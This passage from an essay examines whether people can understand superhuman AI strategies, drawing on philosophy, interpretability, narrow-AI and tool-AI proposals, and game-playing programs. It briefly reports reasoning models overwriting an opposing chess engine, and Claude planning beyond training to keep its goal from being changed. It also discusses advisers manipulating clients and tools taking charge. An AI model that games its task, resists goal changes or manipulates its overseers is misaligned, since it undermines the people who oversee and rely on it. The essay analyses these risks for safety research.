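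If McGinn's position makes sense, Deutsch has confused "no explanation" with "no explanation that people can grasp". Deutsch can answer that rats and monkeys don't explain anything, so they aren't examples of creatures that can explain some things but can never explain others. That leaves consciousness as McGinn's main case, but a problem that people can never solve looks much like one they haven't solved yet.

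The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast raised a more practical difficulty when he asked Deutsch whether all people can explain everything that the smartest people can. He pointed out that about 21 to 24% of Americans fell in the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and that people at this level fail at tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Someone who accepts Deutsch's view could say that these people lack schooling or interest, not capacity. That may be true, but more schooling is little help to someone who has to approve a machine's plan within days.

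### Wolpert's paramecium

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute argues that people almost surely have the kind of limits McGinn describes. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot even conceive of a question, let alone understand the answers to human questions about physics. Wolpert asks whether people might lack some notion that is as basic to understanding reality as the notion of a question. He sets aside things that people can conceive of but will never find out, such as how many cells a particular dinosaur had.

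One of his arguments comes from evolution. Brains use a lot of energy for their weight, so natural selection should have left early humans with about as much intelligence as they needed on the savanna. It would be surprising if that were also exactly enough to understand all of nature.

Another argument is statistical. Every other species that has ever lived lacks the abilities needed to understand nature fully. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if all $n$ cases so far have come out the same way, the probability that the next will too is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. With a billion species, that makes it all but certain that people lack these abilities too. Wolpert admits that the argument is crude. The same calculation would wrongly predict that people can't do long division, because no other species can.

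His most original argument starts from the observation that all human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. Either people are lucky that reality fits the medium they developed for talking to each other, or they can't notice the parts that don't fit.

This may be a good reason for humility about physics, but it has little bearing on the strategies of today's AI systems. A neural network's weights are a finite list of numbers, and a program that runs on an ordinary computer is a finite string of symbols. Everything AlphaZero does can therefore be written as a finite string of symbols, the form that Wolpert finds so restrictive. If people can't follow its ideas, the reason must be that the account is too long or that they lack a concept. This reasoning doesn't cover a machine that went beyond ordinary computation, a possibility Wolpert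 mentions.

He also argues that networks of AI systems bound by self-executing contracts will soon behave in ways that people can't predict even in theory, because no general method can work out what every possible program will do. But that limit would apply to the AI systems too, so it doesn't show that they would understand something people couldn't.

Wolpert expects that within 50 to 100 years people will have successors, biological or artificial, with far greater cognitive abilities. He suggests asking them whether there are things that humans can't conceive. They might say yes without being able to convey a single example.

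### An explanation that takes centuries to read

Deutsch, McGinn and Wolpert argue about what people can understand in principle. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, reads 30 million words a year. She would need about 333 years to read a ten-billion-word explanation of a strategy. On Deutsch's account, this is a shortage of time and memory, so the strategy is still one that people can understand, even though nobody would live to finish the explanation.

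A thousand readers could divide it up and finish in four months. Each could check her own part for mistakes, though they might miss a mistake that appears only when two distant parts are combined. Dividing the reading would help much less with learning, because no one reader would understand the whole idea.

A long explanation may still be worth reading if it covers many cases. A student might spend three years on organic chemistry and then be able to follow thousands of reactions. But if every move in a strategy needed a separate ten-thousand-page justification, the reader would have to start again for each move and would run out of time. So the claim that people could understand a strategy in principle means little without some idea of how long the explanation is, how many decisions it covers and when somebody has to act.

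### Whether capable learners share concepts

Explanations are shorter when both sides share concepts. Two people who know what a mortgage is can discuss one in a few sentences. If capable learners tend to form the same concepts whatever they are made of, even a very skilled machine may share many concepts with people.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth developed, gives a reason to expect this. Take a gas in a sealed box. Its exact state $X$ includes the position and speed of every molecule. But almost everything an observer across the room could ever notice, $Y$, depends on a short summary $f(X)$, which contains little more than the temperature and pressure:

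$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid f(X)).$$

The formula means that someone who knows the summary can predict $Y$ about as well as someone who knows every molecule. A learner with limited memory, whether a physicist or a neural network, therefore benefits from keeping the summary and dropping the rest. If most human concepts are summaries of this kind, machines should find them too.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reaches a similar conclusion from psychology. Experts learn to rely on the smallest set of cues they need to decide what to do, so their concepts are in a sense an optimal solution to the task. Neural networks also learn which features matter, so AI should develop roughly human-like concepts.

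However, the best summary depends on who is using it. Wolpert notes that human working memory holds only about seven items. A concept that reduces a chess position to a few items therefore suits people, but a machine with far more memory needs it less. The advice to put rooks on open files helps someone who can look only a few moves ahead. A player who could see thirty moves ahead might do better with different summaries, even though both play by the same rules.

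Some human experts also have poor concepts. The same review lists occupations in which experience leads to good performance, such as chess and weather forecasting, and others in which it doesn't, including stockbroking, personnel selection and intelligence analysis. Experts in the second group often get little useful feedback. A machine that found good concepts in such a field would not be converging on the experts' concepts, because theirs don't work. In some cases there may be no good concepts to find, since the review suggests that long-range political events are too complex to forecast.

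In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues tested whether vision networks and language models share concepts. Using captioned pictures, they measured the overlap between which pictures a vision network represented as most alike and which captions a language model represented as most alike. Better language models overlapped more with vision networks, and Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different training are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The highest overlap was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and they left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. People also took the photographs and wrote the text, so some of what the networks share may come from people rather than the world.

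Even if networks agreed completely with each other, that would not show that they agree with people. If good learners converge on the concepts that fit the world, they will share human concepts only where people have already found the right ones. Two systems far above human level might share many concepts that people lack, much as everyone in the tenth century lacked the concept behind the air conditioner.

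### Olah's curve

Chris Olah's prediction combines parts of both positions. In 2019 he led a team at OpenAI that studied the internal parts of neural networks to try to work out what the networks had learned. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, by Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019), describes how Olah expected this work to go as networks improved. Olah replied that the description was pretty accurate.

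Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat more powerful ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. As networks become more capable still, their concepts get crisper. Olah found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until around human-level performance. After that, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become "quite alien", making networks harder to interpret again.

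The curve is about reading the mechanism, and Olah was hopeful about how much people could read. He thought researchers could turn a network into code that people understand, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. Gabriel Goh, a colleague on the team, commented under the post that the readable version should be able to replace the original without affecting its final accuracy. People would have to divide up the reading of a program that long.

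Another commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve. Olah called his answer "wild speculation". He thought it must have abstractions that human Go players don't have or anticipate, but added that the same is true even of ordinary image networks, which had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort. So the falling part of his curve describes ideas that are very useful to anyone who can absorb them but take "more and more effort to understand". Ideas can be alien in this sense without being closed to people in McGinn's sense.

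Daniel Filan, reviewing the post a year later, found the evidence weak. Better image classifiers seem to have concepts closer to human ones, but researchers who don't know how a network builds a concept can easily misread it. Even simple concepts may be hard to find. People have no difficulty with their own concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover the details from the brain's wiring. Filan noted that Go players had changed their openings after seeing how programs played, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside a program. Schut and colleagues have since extracted concepts from AlphaZero's chess network.

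The InceptionV1 comparison supports only the rising part of the curve. Olah's prediction of a decline above human level is an extrapolation. Hubinger doubts it, and thinks the decline may appear only because the curve assumes an unaided human reader. With AI assistance, a person might keep up with stronger systems, or her understanding might at least level off. But she would understand a system herself only if the assistants could explain it in terms she could use. Otherwise she would be trusting their claim to understand it.

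### Far above the human level

Researchers could take useful ideas from each new generation of AI systems and record how long the best human experts need to learn each one well enough to use it. On Olah's view, this time should rise steadily once systems pass human level. Deutsch also allows it to rise, but he would expect experts to eventually learn any idea that has an explanation. McGinn and Wolpert would expect experts to be unable to learn some ideas, however much teaching they received.

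Christiano's prediction is mostly about the earlier systems on this chart. He thinks their advantage could come largely from speed and low cost. If so, experts should be able to learn many of their ideas as quickly as they would learn a good colleague's. He claims much less about the wildly superhuman systems he expects later. Wentworth's hypothesis suggests that learning times should stay shortest where an idea summarises a regularity that people already have reason to care about, and that separately built systems should come up with many of the same ideas.

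Deutsch's and McGinn's views are hard to test against each other. If experts failed to learn an idea after ten years, Deutsch could say they needed more time. The evidence would be stronger if separately built systems could quickly teach the idea to one another while every human student failed. The idea would then have an explanation that some minds could follow and people apparently couldn't. The systems would have to teach each other in words, because Deutsch might otherwise object that they were only copying, as when a programmer loads one chess program's weights into another.

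## The argument for narrow systems

Supporters of narrow AI would like to limit each superhuman system to a single task, as AlphaGo was limited to Go. Commentators could not explain AlphaGo's move 37 when it was played, but this mattered little because the program could only choose where to put a stone. Supporters would build one system to schedule trains and another to design drugs, and accept strange strategies from each as long as they affected only that system's task. People would still make the decisions that span these tasks, which are the ones they most need to understand.

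This position allows for narrow strategies that people can't fully understand, but the parts they can't follow must be harmless, and the whole arrangement must be useful enough that people stick with it.

### Services instead of a single mind

Drexler (2019) worked out the most detailed version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts from the tasks people want AI to do, such as translating a letter or steering a car, and calls each one a service. Most earlier writers on superintelligence had imagined a mind with goals.

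His argument separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, but they call an expert intelligent for what she can already do. An expert who took a drug that stopped her forming long-term memories could still solve hard problems that afternoon. AI developers routinely separate the two abilities by freezing a program's weights after training, so that the released program does its job without learning anything more. A general learning algorithm can also produce a system with only one skill, as AlphaZero's did.

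Drexler argues that narrow systems can together be general, because general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities, and developing a capability is itself a task. Suppose a port wants a system to decide the order in which its cranes unload ships. One service interprets the request and asks about anything unclear. Others design, build and test the scheduler, and another monitors it in use and collects data for the next version. None of these services has to modify itself, and the finished scheduler contains none of them. A collection of services that could supply any new service on request would have the breadth of an AGI, although no single system in it would.

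A service may still need broad knowledge. The best translator, on this account, would know psychology, history and chemistry, because any of them might help with a difficult sentence. Its task is still narrow, because it takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. Services like this are more practical than systems that know only one subject, but they lose some of the safety that comes from knowing less.

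### Tasks without enough data

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, doubts that separate services would reach superhuman skill at the most demanding jobs. He contrasts a task-based approach, in which developers optimise a system for each task separately, much as engineers had to design a new appliance for each use of electricity, with a generalisation-based approach. In the second approach, a system acquires skills on some tasks and applies them to new ones with little or no further training. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, learned only to predict the next word, but it beat the best existing systems on many language tasks it had not specifically trained for.

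Ngo expects the task-based approach to work well wherever data are plentiful. It might produce superhuman drivers and automate most of the tasks in medicine or law. But he thinks it would struggle with a job like running a company. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the firm's culture, its competitors and governments, and how all of these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate running a company billions of times, as programmers can with games of Go, and there are too few chief executives to learn from. Human executives manage by reusing skills they learned elsewhere, and Ngo expects AI systems to do the same. Experiments by Eric Michaud and colleagues also suggest that some narrow skills are hard to learn without broader training first.

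One reply is to divide the executive's job into services that forecast demand, estimate a rival's costs and so on. But a person or another service has to combine their answers. If a person does, she can probably give reasons for the company's strategy, but the strategy will be only as good as her judgement. If another service does, it is doing the executive's job, and its developers face the same shortage of data.

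Drexler also allows that developers could train a broad system and then extract a compact one with only the skills they need. This may well work, but someone would have to build a general system first, which is awkward for anyone who favours narrow systems in order to avoid general ones.

### The case for tools

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and argues that governments should stop developers from combining all three at or above the level of the best humans. He calls AI that stays short of this "Tool AI".

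*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, gives examples of the least worrying kinds of AI system, which have only one of three properties (autonomy, generality and high capability). An auction-bidding bot acts by itself but is neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak and passive. AlphaGo is highly capable but plays only Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw and an AGI to a pet tiger, and doesn't claim that tools are safe.

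He thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping there. Some of the most capable systems, including those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are already fairly narrow, and medical researchers could use such tools to work faster. He admits some cures would take longer. Like Drexler, he would also combine components into larger systems that are general and highly capable as a whole, with people monitoring how the parts work together.

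Supporters of narrow systems often fail to distinguish three claims: that a narrow system's strategies can have only limited effects, that its mechanism is easier to interpret, and that its training creates less pressure towards open-ended planning. Any one of these could be true of a system while the other two were false.

### Limited effects

The port's scheduler can only produce a list of which crane lifts which container next, but the effects of that list may reach further. It might place two containers side by side whose chemicals would catch fire if both leaked. To know that the effects are limited, people have to know enough about the system's surroundings to bound the harm any of its possible outputs could cause. They know enough to do this for a program that plays Go, but at the port somebody has to know what is in the containers.

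People can be much less sure of a narrow system when its output goes to other people. A video site's recommender only has to choose what to show next. The writer Gwern mentions in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that YouTube moved from predicting the next video to training its recommender by reinforcement learning. Aguirre himself counts addictive feeds and personalised persuasion among the serious risks of tools. If Yudkowsky is right that people understand the human mind very poorly, keeping the task narrow offers little protection when the task is to influence minds.

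A system's effects also grow with the number of users. Gwern points out that Google Maps only displays routes, but drivers follow them and so change the traffic. Suppose the ring road always takes 30 minutes, while the road through an industrial estate takes 10 minutes plus another minute for every 100 cars. The first driver to take the estate road saves nearly 20 minutes. If an app keeps recommending the quicker road to 2,000 drivers, each recommendation is right when the app makes it, but once all of them are on the estate road, that trip also takes 30 minutes and nobody saves any time.

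Arbital's tic-tac-toe program, which used its transistors as a radio, shows that even a board game takes place in the real world. But to use a physical way out of the game, a program would have to know about it or discover it during training. AlphaZero could do neither, because its training games contained nothing beyond the board. Drexler argues more generally that information missing from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will also be missing from its outputs. A system can infer only some of what it was never given. For example, it could not work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

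General systems, by contrast, have already acted outside the game they were playing. A 2025 update to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which Bondarenko and colleagues set reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through problems step by step, against chess engines. Some of the models modified or overwrote the opposing engine. So Arbital's point counts most against systems that know about the world around the game, including a broadly trained translator if it can also act on what it knows.

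Aguirre wants any system that acts by itself to have a guarantee that limits what it can do. The guarantee would give a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers provide for other dangerous machines. He hopes that mathematical proof could bring the probability close to zero, an approach that Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and others have explored. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. At the port, they might prove that the scheduler never puts two chemicals next to each other if the pair is on a list of dangerous combinations. The proof would hold however strange the schedule was, so nobody would have to understand the schedule to rely on it. It would not protect against a dangerous pair missing from the list.

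### A simpler mechanism

Drexler expects the networks inside narrow systems to remain opaque and warns that it would be "unwise to assume pervasive transparency", so his argument doesn't rely on these systems being easy to read. People can still know which information each component received and which other components it uses. They would expect a system that organises food production to use services for cooking and delivery, but a request about nerve agents would stand out. This monitoring helps people check a system, but it doesn't explain the system's decisions, such as why the port's manager should leave crane four idle for an hour.

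We might expect more than this from narrow systems because a network with fewer skills has fewer things in it to find. A fair test would compare two networks that are equally good at chess, one of them trained only on chess, to see whether people can work out more easily how the chess-only network chooses its moves. It would be no easier if the difficulty lies in the chess itself, because both networks would then contain it. AlphaZero is about as narrow as a superhuman system can be, yet Schut and colleagues needed a research project to teach some of its ideas to four grandmasters. A general system might even be easier to follow in one respect, since it could have learned from books the words people use for its ideas.

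### Pressure to plan

A system that plans far beyond its task may make moves whose purpose lies outside the task, where nobody is looking for it. Drexler argues that thorough optimisation makes this less likely. Engineers who make a car as fast as possible don't end up with one that can carry forty passengers, because the extra seats would slow it down. Similarly, if developers charge a system for the computing power it uses, training should remove skills that don't help with the task. Let $R$ be performance on the task, $C$ the resources used and $\lambda$ the price of those resources. Training then tries to increase

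$$J = R - \lambda C.$$

A skill that adds $\Delta R$ to performance and $\Delta C$ to the resources used is worth keeping only if $\Delta R > \lambda\,\Delta C$, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to resource use. Knowing French uses resources but adds nothing to a crane scheduler's performance, so it fails this test whenever $\lambda$ is above zero. Drexler writes that the optimised components of a system for developing AI would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

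By the same inequality, training should keep any skill whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and planning is often such a skill. Ngo and colleagues describe a system as planning towards goals if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes. They report some of the ingredients of planning even in very narrow systems. In a simple car-racing simulation, networks trained only by reward learned to predict the results of their actions, although nobody had trained them to do so. AlphaZero plans at every move, but its reward depends only on the result of the game, so its training never favoured a move for its effects after the game.

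How far ahead a system plans may therefore matter more than how many tasks it has. Ngo and colleagues are most concerned about goals that extend over long periods, large scales or unfamiliar situations. They think such goals may appear when developers train systems directly on tasks with long time horizons or many available strategies, such as doing original research or running a large organisation, either of which could count as a single task. A system trained only to maximise a company's value over twenty years would be narrow, yet its training could reward it for acquiring money, allies and influence. A chatbot that answers thousands of kinds of question is far more general, but each conversation may last only minutes. The claim about planning is most plausible for systems whose tasks are limited in space, time and scope, and Drexler's argument includes those conditions.

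A system trained only on short tasks may still make long-term plans. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. Ngo and colleagues suggest that goals might likewise extend beyond the training tasks, because a goal without a time limit might be simpler for a network to represent than one that stops at a particular step. They also cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, planned beyond the end of a training episode to keep its goal from being changed. These were general systems that knew a good deal about AI training. A scheduler that has only received data about containers would lack the information to form such a plan.

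*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, describes another way a tool could end up with more power. Someone asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective one, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. A system that writes business plans could propose this, but the port's scheduler can only put containers in order.

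### Whether people would keep the tools

Even if narrow systems were as safe as their supporters hope, their owners might replace them with systems that act by themselves. Gwern calls such systems "agents", and uses "tool" for a system that only provides information and leaves every action to people. He argues that owners will prefer agents because a person who approves each step slows everything down. Suppose a system takes ten seconds to recommend a trade and a person takes another ten to approve it. Removing the person doubles the speed. If a better system needs only one second, each trade still takes eleven seconds with the person, so removing the person makes the process eleven times as fast.

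The person may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the work to the programs and picked among their suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly prepare openings.

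He also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a learner might have to find the hidden point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the right answer changes from no to yes. If it receives random examples, it needs roughly a thousand to locate the point to within a thousandth. If it chooses its own examples, it can test the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the point and repeat. Ten tests are enough, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. AlphaGo's history fits this argument, since imitating human games brought it to professional level and self-play made it superhuman.

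Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions. The proof doesn't show how much better, if at all, the agent would do. It also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

The argument about learning does little to weaken the case for narrow systems, because AlphaGo is both an agent in Gwern's sense and a tool in Aguirre's. It learned by acting, but only on a Go board. Letting a network pick its own training examples doesn't widen its task.

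The economic argument is more serious. An owner who saves time by automating one task can save more by automating the next, so that nobody has to pass the work along. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that developers are already trying to make their systems more agentic because customers want it.

Drexler accepts that owners may hand over control in battles and fast markets, where reaction time matters. He thinks they have much less reason to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice they get. A board that takes a week to decide on a new factory loses little by waiting. But this reply assumes the directors can judge the advice. If they can't, and the system is usually right, a rival that follows such advice without question will do better. The case for narrow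 systems therefore depends, like Christiano's argument, on how well people can check work they couldn't have done, which is disputed.

Neither Drexler nor Aguirre relies on the market alone to keep AI safe. Drexler says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects somebody to build an AGI unless others prevent it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes that governments cap the computing power used for AI and impose strict liability on developers who combine his three properties. Gwern agrees that regulation and fear of disaster could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

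### General systems that only advise

Other proposals keep the system general but remove its ability to act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a "tool-AGI" that would work much like Google Maps. It would calculate which action scores best and display the result, whereas an agent would also carry out the action. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed "oracles" that only answer questions. Bengio's "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Ozzie Gooen's "AI intellectuals" would provide the kind of analysis and judgement that people now seek from human thinkers.

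These proposals address who acts, but a system that never acts may still give advice that nobody understands. Understanding the advice becomes more important, because the main safeguard is a person who reads it and decides what to do. Gwern repeats a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a system's summary of a plan may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or present the plan as attractively as possible. People also tend to check a system less after it has given them good results.

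As a partial remedy, Drexler suggests that developers reward an adviser for good advice about what would follow from each option, whichever one the client chooses. If they reward it for the results its clients get, it may learn to manipulate the clients' decisions. But even an honest and accurate estimate isn't an explanation. If an adviser correctly told a company's directors that a merger had an 80% chance of doubling their profits, they might still not understand why.

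## Does reinforcement learning move away from human strategies?

Training that rewards only results does not keep a system close to human play if a different strategy works better. This is the last premise in the case for incomprehensible strategies, and games allow a fairly direct test of it because there are records of millions of human moves. Differences between a program's moves and human moves still need careful interpretation, because the program may have found a better strategy or may just have faster reflexes, and sometimes it is playing badly in a way that no person would.

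### Move 37

AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, explains in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* that Go players learn from an early age to play this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, and some Go players thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake.

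Scharre (2023) reports in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, based on 30 million moves by human experts. The figure is less remarkable than it sounds. Suppose a position has 250 legal moves and ten sensible candidates share 99% of the probability. The other 240 then average about 1 in 24,000 each. On these assumptions, move 37 was somewhat likelier than a typical move that an expert would dismiss. Experts are right to dismiss nearly all such moves, and move 37 was unusual because it was a very good one.

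Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, was watching from DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the game to the staff. Baker stopped talking when he saw the move. Lanctot recalls that they spent the next hour or two uncertain how the game would unfold and discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. Even people who had built the program did not expect the move and could not explain it at first. Silver says that Go players now consider it reasonable.

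People remember AlphaGo's move 37 because it was so strange, which makes it a poor guide to the program's play as a whole. A better measure would average how much AlphaGo's moves differ from human moves over many ordinary positions.

### One network trained on people, one on itself

DeepMind took such a measurement a year later. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture. One learned to predict human moves from games on KGS, an online Go server. The other, AlphaGo Zero's network, learned only from self-play. The researchers measured how often each network's top choice matched the professional's move in positions from professional games, and how well each network predicted the winner. They later repeated the tests on a larger self-play network trained for longer.

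| Network | Matched the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-play network predicted professional players' moves less accurately than the network trained on human games, but it was much better at Go. Within 24 hours of training, the player that used it was beating the player that used the other network. Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo Zero may be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

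The measured difference is modest. The network trained to imitate people matched the professional's move only 54.3% of the time, presumably because many positions have several good moves. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network, which had never seen a human game, matched it 49.0% of the time. If each side makes 75 moves, the gap of 5.3 percentage points comes to about four moves per player. Those moves might decide the game, but an average can't show whether they do. The two networks may also have disagreed with each other more often than this, since each could match the professionals in different positions.

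In the last row of the table, the larger network was stronger than the smaller one and also matched professionals' moves more often, which doesn't fit the expectation that training leads steadily away from human play. The larger network also beat AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human games, by 89 games to 11. The researchers changed the network's size and training time together, so the table can't show which of them brought it closer to the professionals.

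The right-hand column shows that the self-play networks were also better at predicting who would win a professional game. (A sentence in the paper reverses this, but its table of results is clear.) The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight when they trained the network on human games. Still, AlphaGo Zero's evaluations worked well on positions from human games.

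AlphaGo Zero's training history supports the same conclusion. After three hours it played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours it was using basic ideas about territory and influence. It found several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to favour previously unknown variations. Training took it from random moves towards human play, and then partly beyond it. Much of human Go strategy is effective, so a system rewarded for winning rediscovers it.

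AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from humans. Ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the board, are among the first things a beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

### Too fast, too bold or too strange

Other games have no such measurement, and the evidence is mostly what experts said about the play. The play can surprise them for quite different reasons.

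In a simulated dogfight organised by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced fighter pilot in every round. It often fired while the two aircraft flew straight at each other. Instructors ban this shot in training because the planes may collide. Scharre writes that the program learned the tactic by itself and quotes a pilot who called such precise, split-second shots "almost impossible" for humans.

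Pilots understood why it helps to shoot an enemy who is flying towards them. The program could aim better than a person, and nobody dies in a simulated collision, so the tactic was inhuman only in that people could not, or would not, carry it out.

Programmers can partly separate speed from strategy by slowing a program down. OpenAI gave its Dota 2 program a delay of 200 milliseconds to match human reaction times. The program still coordinated its attacks very precisely and kept constant pressure on its opponents. It also moved its characters around the map more often than human teams do. Faster reflexes can't fully explain this extra movement, although the program could still see the whole map at once.

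Poker offers a clearer example of a new idea. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, partly by making bets far larger than the pot. Noam Brown, one of its developers, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that it sometimes bet around \$10,000 when the pot held \$100 or \$200. Scharre gives a lower figure of up to twenty times the pot. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, who go all in for no reason.

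The idea takes only a little algebra. Suppose the pot holds $P$ and a player bets $b$, either with an unbeatable hand or as a bluff. Her opponent risks $b$ to win $P + b$. He gains nothing on average by calling if the share of her bets that are bluffs is

$$q = \frac{b}{P + 2b}.$$

If a player bets \$100 into a \$100 pot, a third of her bets can be bluffs. If she bets \$2,000, almost half can be (49%). To stop her from profiting by bluffing, her opponent has to call a \$100 bet half the time, but a \$2,000 bet only about 5% of the time. He will therefore fold a lot of good hands and find each decision miserable. Brown remembers experts spending five minutes deciding what to do with the second-best possible hand.

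The professionals had not expected Libratus's overbets, but they could understand them and told Brown they would use them more. They found it much harder to copy how Libratus mixed its bets. Daniel McAulay, one of the losing players, said that it split its bets into as many as five sizes and that no human could do that. A person can learn why an overbet works and still be unable to balance the hands behind each bet size correctly.

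A smaller experiment shows how much the label "inhuman" can depend on the date. M-FOS, a method from 2022, trains a program to influence how its opponent learns over many rounds of the same game. In one such game, the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. The M-FOS program found a strategy called extortion, which ties the two players' average scores together:

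$$s_{\text{me}} - d = \chi\,(s_{\text{you}} - d).$$

Here $d$ is what each player gets if both always betray, and $\chi$ is a number above 1 that the extortioner chooses. If $d = 1$ and $\chi = 3$, the opponent can raise his own score above 1 only by raising the extortioner's by three times as much, so when he gets 1.5, the extortioner gets 2.5.

William Press and Freeman Dyson published this strategy in 2012, so the researchers recognised it. M-FOS found it without being given any information about it. If the experiment had taken place a decade or so earlier, the strategy might have been considered a machine discovery that no human had made, even though it can be written on one line.

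### Two superhuman programs from 2025 and 2026

In the board game Stratego, each player sets out 40 pieces without showing the opponent their ranks, so bluffing matters a great deal. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned by playing against itself, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. The developers note on their website (AtaraxosAI, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*) that the program's strategy stayed fixed. Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses from one game to the next.

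The developers also compared how Ataraxos and human players play. Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026) reports that Ataraxos used some popular bluffs less often than people do, took risks that experienced players usually avoid, and kept pieces that people often sacrifice earlier. Gabriele Farina, one of the developers, told MIT News that a person may be alarmed when their most valuable piece is exposed, but that the program neither overcorrects nor gives away its secrets. In Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), he says that it calculates risk in a way that humans don't.

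Any Stratego player could understand these descriptions, but they only cover tendencies. Knowing that Ataraxos takes more risks of a certain kind doesn't tell a player which risk to take on move 80, and people can't yet explain many of the program's individual decisions. Farina says that people must be able to assess the reasons for a system's recommendations before they rely on them, and that there is still a long way to go. According to RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej*, the team plans to make the program's decisions easier to understand.

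People can also easily mistake surprise at a program's strength for surprise at its strategy. In his assessment of DeepMind's earlier program DeepNash, published in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), former Stratego world champion Vincent de Boer wrote that its level of play surprised him, but he mentioned no strange moves.

Generals.io is an online game in which two players expand across a map, build armies and try to capture each other's hidden base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained to play it, which won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games over two months. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

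An earlier program by Matej Straka started by imitating about nine million moves from strong human games. He dropped this step for the new program because it was no longer needed, not because human play was holding the program back. Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, his account of the project, explains that an untrained program making random moves almost never captures the enemy base, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. Imitation had solved this problem. Straka now solved it without human examples by using a simulator thousands of times faster and practice games that started with the bases close together.

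The published reactions don't suggest that dropping human games made the program's play stranger. It should have if those games had been keeping the play human. The programmer of the best hand-written Generals.io program called this program's ability to move its army in complex situations "phenomenal", which sounds like praise for doing a familiar thing very well.

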